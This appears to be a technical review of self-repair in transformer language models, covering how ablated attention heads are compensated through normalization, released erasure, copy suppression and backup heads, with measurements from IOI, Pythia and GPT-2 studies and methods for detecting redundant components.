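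Repair appeared in every model family, mainly among heads in the later layers. It even affected heads in the last layer of Pythia-1B. That model runs attention and MLP in parallel, so only the final normalization comes after its last heads, and it can evidently restore part of a loss by itself.

On average the repair was partial, and removing a repaired head still made the model's predictions slightly but noticeably worse. Heads 22.11 and 20.6 of Pythia-410M both appear repaired on average, but a plot of 5,000 individual tokens shows that the amount of repair varied widely. On some tokens there was hardly any repair, and on others there was so much that the model did better without the head. For head 20.14, there was no clear relation between how much the head contributed to a prediction and how much removing it worsened that prediction, although its contributions were sometimes large.

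McGrath and colleagues had seen similar disorder with whole layers. Rushing and Nanda had hoped that a smaller intervention would give cleaner results, but it didn't. Rushing and Nanda conclude that a rule like "late heads are 70 percent repaired" is plainly false, and that a single simple mechanism is unlikely. Someone proving a bound therefore cannot measure a repair rate on a sample and then assume that every input gets that much repair, or that none gets more.

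### How the design of the experiment shapes the result

The result depends on what replaces the ablated output, as it does when testing sufficiency. Rushing and Nanda compared zero, mean and resample ablation on a last-layer head of Pythia-160M. Zeroing sometimes raised the correct token's logit on text where the head had been helping. Only the normalization comes after that head, so the improvement must have come from the normalization rescaling what was left. Other heads were less sensitive to the choice of replacement. Rushing and Nanda advise avoiding zero ablation or holding the normalization fixed.

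Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a more general criticism. They studied neurons that distinguish true statements from false ones in four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each statement has a partner that differs only in the asserted fact. Let m be the average of the neuron's values on the two statements, and let Δ be its value on the partner minus its value on the statement itself. Replacing the neuron's value with v then amounts to a dose

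λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes its information about truth, and −1 gives it the value it has on the partner.

Suppose a neuron has the value 4 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner, so m = 3. On the true statement Δ is −2, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = −3, which reverses the signal and triples its strength instead of removing it. On the false statement Δ is 2, and setting the neuron to zero gives λ = +3, which triples the original signal. Mean ablation gives a λ close to 0 on average, but λ can be far from 0 when the two values are close together, because the formula divides by their difference. With resampling, λ depends on which other input supplies the replacement.

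Most of the downstream units that Ahmad and colleagues examined changed their contribution roughly in proportion to the dose between 1 and −1. A standard ablation study therefore measures the response to an uncontrolled dose that differs from input to input. This may explain some of the scatter in Rushing and Nanda's data, although Ahmad and colleagues studied one true-or-false task, not general text.

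Mean ablation, which replaces a head's output with its average, can also give a different result from averaging the effects of many resampled runs. Suppose a backup responds only when the head's output drops below 1, and resampling gives outputs of 0 and 3 equally often. The backup then responds in half of the resampled runs. Mean ablation sets the output to 1.5 every time, so the backup never responds, and an experimenter who used only mean ablation would conclude that it does not exist.

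Rushing and Nanda looked at the top 2 percent of tokens because most heads do something useful on only a few. An average over all text would consist mainly of tokens on which the head contributes little directly. But the filter selects tokens that the head strongly predicts, and other components are probably predicting them too, which increases the share of repair that comes from normalization. It also leaves out the other 98 percent of tokens, where a head might matter because of what it passes on to later heads.

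Expressing self-repair as a percentage can also mislead when a head's contribution is small. If a head contributes 0.01 and the rest of the network shifts by 0.2 for unrelated reasons, the calculated repair is 2,000 percent. When Rushing and Nanda report fractions, they limit each token's figure to between 0 and 100 percent. This removes the absurd values but also hides overcorrection and breakage. Three tokens with repair of 300, −300 and 0 percent average 0 percent before the limits are applied and 33 percent after. A safer summary divides the average repair by the average direct effect, so that tokens with tiny contributions cannot dominate.

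Even a good average does little to support a guarantee that must hold on every input, because a network that repairs 60 percent of the loss of a head on average may repair none of it on some inputs and overcorrect on others.

### Larger and newer models

Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed recent measurements in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*. They returned to the IOI task and zeroed the heads that retrieve the right name. In GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model, removing ten of these heads triggered 0.97 logits of repair. When they removed more heads, the lost contributions would have reversed the model's preference without repair, but on average the model still favored the right name. They also found repair in Llama 3.1 8B.

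Gupta and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether repair changes with model size. The Pythia models suit this comparison because they were all trained on the same data in the same order. Gupta and colleagues adjusted the ablation until each model lost about 0.8 logits of direct contribution, then measured the outcome on 2,000 new prompts. Removing a fixed number of heads would have made the comparison unfair, since ten heads contribute anywhere from 1.3 to 3.7 logits depending on the model. In a second run, they fixed the outputs of the heads that had responded most to the ablation at their values in the intact model.

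| Pythia model | Contribution removed | Fall in the score | Share restored | Fall with backups held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 108% | 0.08 |
| 1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 128% | −0.13 |
| 1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 104% | 0.35 |
| 2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 46% | 1.32 |
| 6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 32% | 0.68 |
| 12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 32% | 0.88 |

A negative fall means that the score went up, so the three smaller models overcorrected, while the two largest recovered about a third of the loss. Low net repair should make it easier to show that a circuit in a large model is necessary, but the last column shows that it is not evidence that a model has no backups. In the 12B model, the changes in the other attention heads' direct contributions added up to only 0.07 logits, yet preventing the main responders from changing made the damage 0.30 logits worse, enough to cancel the repair entirely.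 There were 34 of these responders, compared with a single head in the 1B model. Large models may have many backups whose effects partly cancel, but Gupta and colleagues have not yet tested this explanation.

The trend calls for some caution because it rests on one trained model per size, one task, and zero ablation. The 32 percent for Pythia-6.9B is also well below the 70 percent that McGrath and colleagues found in a model of about the same size. The two studies differ in task, in replacement method, and in whether they removed selected heads or whole layers, so it is unclear how much of the gap is due to the models. None of the self-repair measurements described here involves a model with more than 12 billion parameters.

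Gupta and colleagues also found repair after quantization, a kind of damage that occurs outside the laboratory. Quantization stores a model's weights at lower precision to reduce the resources needed to run it. When they quantized ten retrieval heads in Pythia-410M with deliberately poor settings, those heads lost 1.70 logits of direct contribution, but the score fell by only 0.54. When they used better settings and compared model sizes, the share of the loss that reached the output rose from 55 percent in Pythia-410M to 91 percent in Pythia-12B, and from 41 percent to 98 percent between the smallest and largest models tested in OPT, another open model family. So a stable test score after compression does not show that the circuit is intact, and how well a small model tolerates compression is a poor guide to how well a large one will.

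Newer model families may respond to ablation in ways that older ones do not. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2026) compares the vectors that successive layers write to the residual stream. In Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2, each layer tends to reverse part of what the previous layer wrote, even without ablation, and it reverses more when the previous layer writes more. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not show this pattern.

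Removing a layer's output from such a model should also shrink the next layer's correction. If that correction had been lowering the answer's score, the formula would count the change as self-repair. Patrawala and colleagues measured the vectors' directions, not their effect on the answer, so their results do not show how much this would contribute. But GPT-2 small, the source of most of what researchers know about backups, is one of the models without the pattern.

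### Whether partial repair changes the circuit

Rushing and Nanda argue that self-repair is less damaging to circuit research than it may seem. To find a circuit, a researcher only has to decide whether each component belongs in it, and does not need its exact effect. A few components also matter far more than the rest. Suppose two heads have effects of 1.0 and 0.8 and all the others are below 0.02. If the network repairs 70 percent of every loss, the two main heads still have measured effects of 0.30 and 0.24, and the researcher picks the same circuit. McGrath and colleagues likewise expect automated searches to keep some signal as long as repair is incomplete.

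The argument weakens when repair is uneven. A head that contributes 0.5 but is 90 percent repaired will show a total effect of 0.05, and so rank below an unrepaired head that contributes 0.1. Rushing and Nanda concede that borderline components can therefore end up on the wrong side of the cutoff, and that repair can be complete or excessive on narrow sets of inputs. Researchers usually look for circuits on such narrow sets. The IOI task is one, and there the network made up for nearly all of the loss when all three name movers were removed.

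Incomplete repair also does nothing to reveal the backups, which have almost no effect to begin with while the model is intact.

A circuit may be easy to find without being necessary. If the rest of the network repairs 70 percent of the loss, deleting the circuit lowers the score by only 30 percent of what the circuit was contributing.

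## Finding out what does the repairing

A self-repair measurement shows how much of the score came back, but not what restored it. Rushing and Nanda split the total for an ablated head into three parts:

self-repair = Σ ΔDE of later heads + Σ ΔDE of later MLP layers + the effect of the final normalization,

where ΔDE is again a change in direct effect. Several mechanisms contribute to these parts, and they matter differently to a guarantee. Some only make the ablated component look less important than it was. Others can produce the answer in its absence, and only those threaten a claim that the component is necessary.

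### Normalization

Suppose an experimenter ablates a head that has nothing after it except the final normalization. Let r be the final residual stream, S the factor the model divides it by, and L the direction that reads off the correct token's score. Then

logit = ⟨r, L⟩ / S.

The ablation changes the stream by Δh and the factor from S to S′, so the new logit is ⟨r + Δh, L⟩ / S′. With the old factor, the change in the head's direct effect is ΔDE = ⟨Δh, L⟩ / S. Substituting this and subtracting the old logit gives the formula that Rushing and Nanda derive:

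Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1)·logit + (S/S′)·ΔDE.

Suppose the correct token has a logit of 15, the head loses a direct effect of 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02. The first term is 0.02 × 15 = 0.30 and the second is 1.02 × (−0.5) = −0.51, so the logit falls by only 0.21. The self-repair is 0.29, more than half of the 0.5 lost, even though no component has reacted to the loss.

This happens only if the ablation shrinks the stream. It usually does, because components that predict the same token write in similar directions. If r is the stream and h is the head's output, removing h changes the squared length of the stream from ‖r‖² to ‖r‖² − 2⟨r, h⟩ + ‖h‖². An h that is a tenth as long as r and has a cosine of 0.25 with it is enough for the ratio of 1.02. Rushing and Nanda measured the ratio for head 11.2 of Pythia-160M on the tokens where the head contributed most. It was above 1 in 91 percent of cases under resampling,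 99 percent under mean ablation and every case under zero ablation.

The final normalization multiplies all the logits by the same positive number, so it cannot change their order. If removing a head turns a lead of 2 logits into a deficit of 1, the rescaling makes the deficit 1.02. Layer norm also adds a learned offset that doesn't scale, so in GPT-2 this holds only for the rest of the score. Normalization can therefore restore some of the model's confidence in an answer that is still ahead, but it cannot put a lost answer back in the lead. Its effect is also smaller when the score is a difference between two logits. The ratio that restored 0.30 to a logit of 15 adds only 0.07 to the IOI task's average margin of 3.56.

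Rushing and Nanda estimate that normalization restores around 30 percent of a head's direct effect, averaged over many layers and models. They advise reading this as a sign that the mechanism matters rather than as a precise figure. The estimate uses the same selected tokens and capped percentages as their other fractions. Because the uncapped values are often far above 100 percent, the average could partly mean that normalization's effect exceeds the head's whole contribution on 30 percent of tokens. They also sometimes describe the 30 percent as a share of the repair, which is a different quantity. If a head contributes 1 logit and the network restores 0.6 logits, including 0.3 from normalization, then normalization accounts for 30 percent of the direct effect but half of the repair.

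The usual test is to repeat the ablation with the normalization factors held at their intact values. Any repair that remains must come from components. Gong and colleagues did this for the IOI backups, which kept about 80 percent of their growth in importance. Another option is to use a model without normalization. Baroni and Schaeffer (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, removed it from every GPT-2 model with a small loss of accuracy, and direct effects in the resulting models are exact. Normalization could not explain any self-repair in these altered models, but a result about them might not hold for the originals.

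Ahmad and colleagues found that normalization explained at most 4.5 percent of the responses they checked. This is compatible with the 30 percent figure because they swapped a neuron's value for its value on an opposite statement. The swap replaces one vector in the stream with another, which doesn't necessarily reduce the stream's norm. They still recommend holding normalization fixed in deletion experiments.

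A similar effect occurs inside attention heads, because a head's attention weights must add up to 1. Suppose a head gives a weight of 0.45 to each of two tokens that carry the same information, and 0.10 to everything else. If an experimenter blocks one of the two, the other's weight rises to 0.45/0.55 = 0.82. The total weight on that information falls only from 0.90 to 0.82, so each token seems to contribute just 0.08, but blocking both removes the full 0.90. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) reports self-repair among attention scores in Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models, and compares the effect of joint ablations with the sum of individual ones.

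### Erasure that stops

Some components lower the correct token's logit while the model is intact. Suppose an early component P adds x to that logit, and a later component N reads P's output and adds −0.7x, so together they contribute 0.3x. Removing P also removes N's contribution, so the logit falls by 0.3x instead of by P's direct effect of x, and the formula gives 0.7x of self-repair. Rushing and Nanda call this anti-erasure. It requires N to respond to P. If a third component drove them both, removing P would leave N's −0.7x in place and there would be no self-repair.

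In this example, the repair is 70 percent even though the pair's entire contribution is lost, falling from 0.3x before the removal to zero after it. No other component has taken over P's job, so P is as necessary as it would be in a network without repair. Its direct effect was an overestimate of how much of its output reached the answer.

Much of the Hydra effect is weaker erasure. McGrath and colleagues found that the response to an ablation shifts from attention layers to MLP layers with depth. At layer 23, where the response was most predictable, almost all of it came from MLP layers erasing less. Other components taking over the lost work better describes the response to ablating earlier layers.

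Rushing and Nanda traced the effect to individual neurons. They ablated head 10.11 of Pythia-160M, which comes just before the last MLP layer, and looked at the tokens where that layer repaired the most. The neuron that contributed most to the repair had usually suppressed the correct token before the ablation and suppressed it less afterward. A few neurons often account for much of the repair. In Llama 7B, the most active repairing neuron made up for at least 10 percent of a head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases, even though the layer has 11,008 neurons.

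But they vary from token to token. In the Pythia-160M experiment, no neuron was among the top ten on more than 16 percent of tokens. About 40 percent of the neurons in the last layer also changed their contributions slightly, in both directions, and these changes largely cancelled. A prover therefore can't identify a few erasing neurons from a sample of prompts and assume the rest of the layer does nothing.

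Erasure may be a very general property of MLP layers. *Closed Gates Leak* (2026) describes a damping effect in language models with gated MLP layers (the design in Llama and Gemma, where one signal controls how much of another passes). Each layer removes 10 to 47 percent of any direction in the stream, which explains why adjacent layers tend to cancel each other, a pattern Patrawala and colleagues described. If a layer removes 20 percent of whatever it receives, deleting a component that wrote 1.0 lowers the stream after that layer by only 0.8. The other 0.2 counts as self-repair, even if no neuron specializes in opposing that component.

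Ahmad and colleagues argue that self-repair in general is the release of such opposition. In each of their four models, one or two neurons carry slightly more than half of the preference for the right verdict on whether a statement is true. They measured how much each of 81 later units contributed as they varied the dose λ of these neurons' signal, and fitted

contribution = own + γλ,

with λ on the same scale as before, from 1 (intact) through 0 (signal removed) to −1 (signal reversed). Of the 81 units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Ahmad and colleagues call units with negative slopes counterweights. (They had chosen units whose output clearly relates to words for truth or falsity, so the proportion says little about the rest of the network.)

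One counterweight neuron in Gemma 2 contributes −2.1 in the intact model, summed over a true statement and its false partner, and +1.1 when the signal is reversed (λ = −1). A component that only erases part of its input would also change sign, since one that writes −0.7 times its input writes +0.7x when the input changes from x to −x. The sign change alone therefore doesn't show that the neuron has become a backup. Linear interpolation between the two measurements gives a contribution of about −0.5 when the signal is removed (λ = 0). On that estimate, removing the signal weakens the neuron's opposition but doesn't make it supply the answer.

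A practical advantage of this account is that the size of γ can be partly estimated from the weights. Ahmad and colleagues compared the direction in which the main neurons write with the directions each later unit reads. Units with closer alignment tended to have larger slopes in all four models, with rank correlations between 0.55 and 0.82. However, one cannot tell from the alignment whether a unit opposes the signal or passes it on.

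### Copy suppression

The best-understood case of erasure is head 10.7 of GPT-2 small, one of the two negative name movers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, describe its mechanism in three steps:

1. Earlier components predict a token that has already appeared in the text. After "All's fair in love and", they predict "love".
2. Head 10.7 detects this prediction and attends to the earlier "love".
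3. The head lowers the score of "love", which leaves more probability for "war".

The weights support this account. For 95.7 percent of the tokens in the vocabulary, predicting a token makes the head attend most strongly to that token. For 84.7 percent, attending to a token puts it among the ten whose scores the head lowers most. McDougall and colleagues removed everything the head does except copy suppression and preserved 76.9 percent of its effect on the model's predictions over ordinary web text.

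In the IOI task, the name movers predict "Mary", a name already in the sentence, and the negative heads suppress that prediction. Removing the name movers removes the prediction, so the negative heads have nothing left to suppress. To measure how much this drop in suppression contributes to self-repair, McDougall and colleagues divided each later component's change in contribution by the sum of all such changes. The negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, together accounted for 39 percent. This is a share of the net repair, because some components changed in the opposite direction.

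To check that the name movers control these heads, they replaced only the part of the negative heads' input that comes from the name movers, using its value on sentences with three unrelated names. The two heads then attended almost equally to both names, with a difference in attention of 0.08 for head 10.7 and 0.0006 for head 11.10. Heads that attend equally to "Mary" and "John" have little effect on which name the model predicts. Losing the name movers' normal input can therefore bring these heads' opposition to the correct name close to zero, but it cannot make them promote that name.

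The suppressors also repair each other. Once head 10.7 has pushed a token down, head 11.10 has less to suppress, so removing head 10.7 makes head 11.10 do more. Ahmad and colleagues found the same link while varying the signal from name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Head 11.10 was the only later head whose response was clearly curved. When they also controlled head 10.7, that response became a straight line almost four times as steep. Deleting one suppressor is therefore unlikely to remove all the suppression.

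The account of what the negative heads read is incomplete. McDougall and colleagues found that head 10.7 responds to more than the prediction itself. The part of the name movers' output along the direction that raises the score of "Mary" mattered slightly less for the head's attention than the rest of that output, and they do not know what the rest represents.

### Heads that act when a task is left undone

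The remaining repair in the IOI task comes largely from heads that add little until the name movers are gone. Backups and negative heads react to the name movers in opposite ways:

| Head | When the name movers predict "Mary" | Effect of attending to "Mary" | When the name movers are gone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | Attends to it more | Lowers its score | Suppresses it less |
| Backup | Attends to it less | Raises its score | Copies it more |

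McDougall and colleagues derived the attention column from the weights by combining the matrices that produce the name movers' output with those that determine where later heads attend. Rushing and Nanda propose that earlier components leave a signal in the stream that a name needs copying. The first heads that read this signal and can copy the name do so, and their output also signals that the name has been copied. If an experimenter removes those heads, the first signal remains but the second is missing, so a later head copies the name.

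Two of their experiments support this. In one, they gave the backup heads the residual stream that the name movers normally read, and the backups began to copy names. In the other, they added a head's own output back into its input. The direct effect of head 21.1 in GPT-2 Medium fell further the more they added, as expected if the head stops when its input shows that its task is done. Some other heads wrote more instead.

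The eight backup heads in the IOI circuit, however, already contributed an average of 0.07 logits each in the intact model on Gong and colleagues' prompts. Two of them, heads 9.0 and 9.7, are in the same layer as name movers 9.6 and 9.9. They receive their input before those name movers write their output, so their own output cannot change when the name movers are removed. Any importance they gain must come from what happens later in the network.

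Ahmad and colleagues conclude that the reported backup behavior of these heads is the release of a coupling that was already active, rather than the heads switching on. They varied the signal from heads 9.6 and 9.9 and found that seven of the ten circuit heads in later layers responded almost linearly, all with negative slopes. Head 10.7 had by far the steepest slope, at −0.89. The seven included four of Wang and colleagues' backups and name mover 10.0, so one of the supposed primary heads behaves partly like a backup for the other two. Backups 10.1 and 10.6 showed no measurable response.

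A straight line rules out a head that does nothing until the signal falls below some threshold, but it doesn't show that the head was opposing the answer beforehand. A head with own = 0.1 and γ = −0.1 contributes 0 in the intact model and 0.1 when λ is 0, so it is both a counterweight and an idle backup. Head B in the toy network is similar. Ahmad and colleagues tested no doses above 1, where an idle backup would stay at zero and a real counterweight would oppose the answer more strongly. The coupling is always present in the weights, but a prover needs to know what the head writes on the inputs the guarantee covers.

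### Active and idle mechanisms in a proof

| Mechanism | In the intact model | Can it produce the answer after the removal? | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalization | Active on every input | No, it only rescales what is left | Hold the normalization factors at their intact values |
| Erasure | Active, and lowers the score | No, unless something else writes the answer | Look for later components whose negative contributions shrink |
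| Copy suppression | Active when earlier components predict a token already in the text | No, unless something else writes the answer | Replace the part of the head's input that comes from those components |
| Backup heads | Idle or nearly idle on the task | Yes | Hold the heads at their intact outputs and see whether the score falls further |

A proof about the intact model has to account for the mechanisms active on every input. If P writes x and N subtracts 0.7x, a bound that counts only P will be more than three times too high. N subtracts a lot only when P writes a lot, so interval bounds that treat the two as independent will combine the weakest P with the strongest N, a combination that doesn't occur.

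An idle backup takes less work in such a proof, because for a lower bound on the score the prover only has to show that the backup never subtracts from it on the allowed inputs, as with head B. Backups take more work than erasers in a proof that a behavior disappears when someone deletes the circuit. Erasers can do little harm to that proof, but any backup could supply the behavior, so the prover has to bound what each one writes in the altered network.

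### Why networks repair themselves

Evidence from other models counts against Wang and colleagues' suggestion that dropout creates backups. The Pythia models repair themselves, as the Chinchilla-type model does, and McDougall and colleagues note that the Pythia models were trained without dropout. They also found a weaker form of copy suppression in those models. To show that dropout even strengthens repair, researchers would need to compare models that differ only in whether they were trained with it.

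McGrath and colleagues propose a substitute, which they call natural dropout. If training updates occasionally break a component, a network that can tolerate the damage will do better during training, even though nothing breaks when people use the finished model. They present this as a conjecture and do not test it.

Copy suppression may need no such explanation, because it is useful even when no component has been removed. Removing head 10.7's direct contribution changes GPT-2 small from overconfident to underconfident on average. McDougall and colleagues aren't sure why the head formed, but they think it may have been to limit overconfidence or to correct crude copying by earlier layers, and in either case self-repair would be a by-product.

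The iterative inference hypothesis explains more of the evidence. Under this hypothesis, the residual stream holds a current guess at the answer, and each layer reduces the error in that guess. If one layer fails to reduce the error, the next layer still can, so repair needs no dedicated backup circuit. Rushing and Nanda point out that the IOI backup heads also copy names in ordinary text, which suggests that several heads can copy names and the earliest one usually does it before the others.

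*Is One Layer Enough?* (2026) offers some indirect support from transformers that make predictions from tables of data. When the experimenters skipped a middle or late layer, the following layers repaired much of the damage, but they did not recover from the loss of an early one. A model that applied a single block repeatedly performed about as well as one with six separate layers. This shows that repeated small improvements can achieve that performance, but not that the six-layer model works that way.

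Rushing and Nanda also list evidence against the hypothesis. In their experience, the heads that track previous tokens and those that continue repeated sequences do not seem to be repaired. The S-inhibition heads are part of a multi-step circuit that later layers could not easily repeat. Iterative inference may therefore describe the last steps toward an answer better than the steps that prepare for it. If the hypothesis is right, backups will be hard to find, because any later head with the right skill is a candidate.

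A more skeptical explanation is that ablation itself creates the repair. It can put the network into a state that no input would produce, and training never shaped the network's behavior there. Rushing and Nanda first assumed that models repaired themselves on purpose, but they began to doubt this when they discovered the role of normalization. They suspect that many other cases could also be uninteresting side effects.

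*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines a hidden pathway as any part of a network that is inactive on natural inputs but becomes active and affects behavior under an intervention. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu (2026) planted such pathways in pretrained language models. They stayed inactive on every benchmark prompt and left the models' behavior unchanged. Liu then applied distributed alignment search, which trains an intervention to find the direction in a model's activations that controls an answer. On a task about gender, 81 to 100 percent of the method's successes depended mainly on the planted pathways.

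That method searches for whatever works, and an ordinary ablation doesn't, so the figure can't be applied to self-repair. The IOI backups also copy names in unmodified text, which a pure artefact would not do. The objection is stronger against normalization repair under zero ablation and against findings that rest on a single kind of replacement.

How much the objection helps depends on the guarantee. A pathway that activates only in states the intact model can never reach cannot affect a theorem about the intact model. But if a developer deletes a circuit and deploys the result, the ablated state becomes the normal one. Every input then produces the conditions that activate the pathway, and the behavior it restores is real regardless of how the pathway arose.

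## Searching for the backups that a circuit leaves out

A developer who wants to delete a behavior has to find whatever could restore it. Wang and colleagues saw how difficult this is when they tested the completeness of their IOI circuit, which already included the eight backup name movers and reached 87 percent of the model's performance. They removed ten random subsets of heads, then each class of heads in turn, and the circuit and the model stayed close. But their greedy search found gaps between the two of up to 3.09 logits, or 87 percent of the model's original logit difference.

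At each step, the search drew ten random candidates from what was left of the circuit and removed the one that made the most difference. One of the sets it found consists of a negative name mover (10.7), an induction head (5.5) and both previous-token heads (2.2 and 4.11). After such a removal, the circuit and the model differ only in the heads outside the circuit, so those heads must matter a great deal in these cases. Wang and colleagues could not say which heads were responsible, or why removing these mixtures of classes exposed them.

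They also tested a simpler circuit without the backups or the negative name movers. It was more faithful, with a gap of 0.1 logits from the model compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so anyone choosing between the two on faithfulness alone would have picked it. Random and class-wise removals were enough to show that the simpler circuit was incomplete, but the greedy search found similarly large gaps in both circuits. Adding the backups had therefore fixed only the failures that the easier tests could detect.

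### Why testing one component at a time fails

In the toy network, where head B backs up head A, a ranking by single removals misses both heads. A slightly better search removes heads one after another and restores only those whose removal does harm. If it tests A first, it discards A, finds that B has become essential, and reports B as the whole circuit. If it starts with B, it reports A.

Removing both heads together reveals the redundancy, but the number of combinations grows quickly. The 144 heads of GPT-2 small form 10,296 pairs, 487,344 triples and more than 10⁴³ subsets, so only a short list of heads can be tested exhaustively. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (2026) tests all 1,024 combinations of ten IOI heads on five samples of prompts. The most redundant pair was induction head 5.5 and duplicate-token head 3.0, which signal the repeated name by different routes.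 Three heads that had looked unimportant when patched individually, including name movers 9.9 and 10.0, made substantial contributions in pairs. Because all ten heads came from the published circuit, the test could not have revealed a backup outside it.

*Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (Ye, 2026) measured how much removing heads one at a time can understate the damage from removing them together. Ye trained small four-layer transformers to reverse or sort lists of numbers, then tested them on longer lists than those used in training. In the sorting models, removing certain heads one at a time lowered accuracy by an average of 3.1 percentage points, while removing them together lowered it by 43.8 points. In one of the ten models, accuracy rose by an average of half a point when the heads were removed individually, but fell from 73 percent to zero when they were all removed.

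Ye describes the joint damage as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares it with the average for a single head. Losing several heads would do more damage than losing one even without redundancy. Ye's counts suggest three or four such heads per model. Their individual effects would then add up to a loss of about 11 points, and the joint loss is roughly four times that. The corresponding ratio for the IOI name movers and their backups was 1.9.

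Ye was mainly interested in gradient attribution, which estimates a component's importance from how sensitive the model's error is to small changes in its weights. This takes much less computation than ablating every component. Its ranking agreed fairly well with ablation on reversal (a rank correlation of 0.72) but poorly on sorting (0.27 on average, and −0.18 in one model). The redundant heads had large gradients, but ablating any one of them had little effect, which Ye counts as an error of the gradient method. This mismatch is useful in a search for redundancy, because it suggests that other components can compensate for the ablated head. It won't reveal a completely idle backup, which may have no gradient either.

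### Corrupting a clean run and restoring a corrupted one

A researcher can patch a component in two directions. Noising is resample ablation: during a run on a clean input, one component gets the value it has on a corrupted input, such as an IOI sentence with different names. Denoising is the reverse: the researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and restores one component to its clean value. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, show that the two tests miss different parts of a circuit. They treat the connections into a component as one of three logic gates:

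| Gate | Condition for the full effect | Noising one input | Denoising one input |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | All inputs are present | Breaks the gate, so the test finds every input | Does nothing while another input is still corrupted |
| OR | Any one input is present | Does nothing while another input is still clean | Switches the gate on, so the test finds every input |
| ADDER | Each input adds its own share | Removes one share | Restores one share |

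Most methods for finding circuits rely on noising, so they tend to miss branches of OR gates. Gradient-based estimates find none of the branches, because noising any one branch alone has no effect. Methods that remove connections one after another, or that learn which connections to keep, usually keep only one branch, and which one depends on the search order or on random starting values.

Chen and colleagues also work out that the smallest fully faithful circuit includes only one branch of each OR gate. A search that rewards both faithfulness and small size therefore favors circuits without backups, however well the search works.

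Their remedy is to run both noising and denoising tests. Connections that appear only under noising belong to AND gates, those that appear only under denoising belong to OR gates, and those that appear under both belong to ADDER gates. They tried this on GPT-2 small with IOI, predicting a later year, and grammatical agreement. Removing the combined circuits damaged the model more than removing noising-only circuits of the same size. The combined circuits also varied less between random seeds. In the IOI task, the OR gates almost always joined heads of the same class, as expected if those heads can replace each other.

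The method's user must choose how many connections each test keeps. If noising keeps many more than denoising, some ADDER connections will look like AND connections. Chen and colleagues keep equal numbers, which gave acceptable results in their checks. They also concede that the combined circuits are no more faithful than the usual ones. This is a weakness only if the goal is to reproduce the behavior, since removing it requires the extra branches.

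An idle backup is harder to find than a branch of an OR gate that is always active. In the toy network, let s = 1 be the clean input and s = 0 the corrupted one:

| Head patched | Clean run, head's output taken from the corrupted run | Corrupted run, head's output taken from the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| A | Score stays at 3 | Score rises from 0 to 3 |
| B | Score stays at 3 | Score stays at 0 |

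Denoising finds A but not B, because B writes 0 on both inputs and patching its output only replaces one 0 with another. Patching B's input works better, because B writes 3 if the researcher runs the network on s = 0 but gives B alone the value s = 1. Chen and colleagues patch connections rather than whole heads, so their denoising test can in principle find the connection from s to B, although B's connection to the output would still appear to have no effect.

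### Interaction effects

Real components rarely behave like clean logic gates. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, reach a more general version of the same result through causal mediation analysis, a branch of statistics that divides an effect among the paths it takes. Let x be the clean input and x′ the corrupted one, and let Y(x, M(x′)) be the score when the model runs on x while component M keeps its output from x′. Noising and denoising then measure two different quantities:

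- natural indirect effect (noising): NIE = Y(x) − Y(x, M(x′))
- pure indirect effect (denoising): PIE = Y(x′, M(x)) − Y(x′)

The difference between them is the interaction effect, INT, so

NIE = PIE + INT.

The NIE includes INT, which measures how much the component's effect depends on whether the rest of the model is processing the clean or the corrupted input. Researchers nevertheless usually read the NIE as the component's own contribution. For head A in the toy network, the PIE is 3, the NIE is 0 and INT is −3. A negative INT means the component adds less when the rest of the model is processing the clean input, as happens when something else can do the same job.

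The size of INT has an upper bound. Let δ_M be the change in the component's output between the two inputs, δ_R the change in everything that bypasses the component on its way to later layers, and Ψ the function that turns the residual stream at that point into the score. Then

|INT| ≤ ‖δ_M‖ · ‖δ_R‖ · max ‖∇²Ψ‖,

where ∇²Ψ is the matrix of second derivatives, which measures how sharply Ψ curves, and the maximum is over the states between the four runs. INT is therefore small when the two inputs are similar or when the later layers respond almost linearly. It is exactly zero when the component writes the same thing on both inputs. That is the case for head B, whose NIE, PIE and INT are all 0, so a small INT does not show that a component is irrelevant.

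The bound explains why the problem is easy to overlook. When the corrupted IOI sentences only swapped the two names, rankings of GPT-2 small's heads by NIE and by PIE had a correlation of 0.92. With three unrelated names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was only 0.15. Researchers often test circuit-finding methods on small transformers compiled from known programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 of these and found essentially no interaction in 99, so a method can do well on that benchmark without handling interactions.

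In GPT-2 small, name mover 9.9 has the highest PIE of any head, at 2.575. Its INT of −2.281 cancels most of this, leaving an NIE of 0.294, which ranks twelfth. The four backups that behave most like name movers rank between 4th and 12th by PIE but between 15th and 128th by NIE. Ranking by PIE would have found these backups, but it misses other heads. The nine duplicate-token, induction and previous-token heads all rank in the top 26 by NIE, but only one of them does by PIE. These heads detect a repeated name, and the corrupted sentences do not contain one.

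A head with a negative INT is not necessarily a backup for the name movers either. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues removed the name movers as a group, three of those four backups (9.0, 10.1 and 10.10) kept about the same effect as before. The effect of head 10.2, which has a small INT, rose from 0.05 to 0.31. Head 11.2 went from hurting performance by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. So, at least with this kind of replacement, not all eight published backups meet the definition of a backup component, and scores for individual heads cannot show which ones do.

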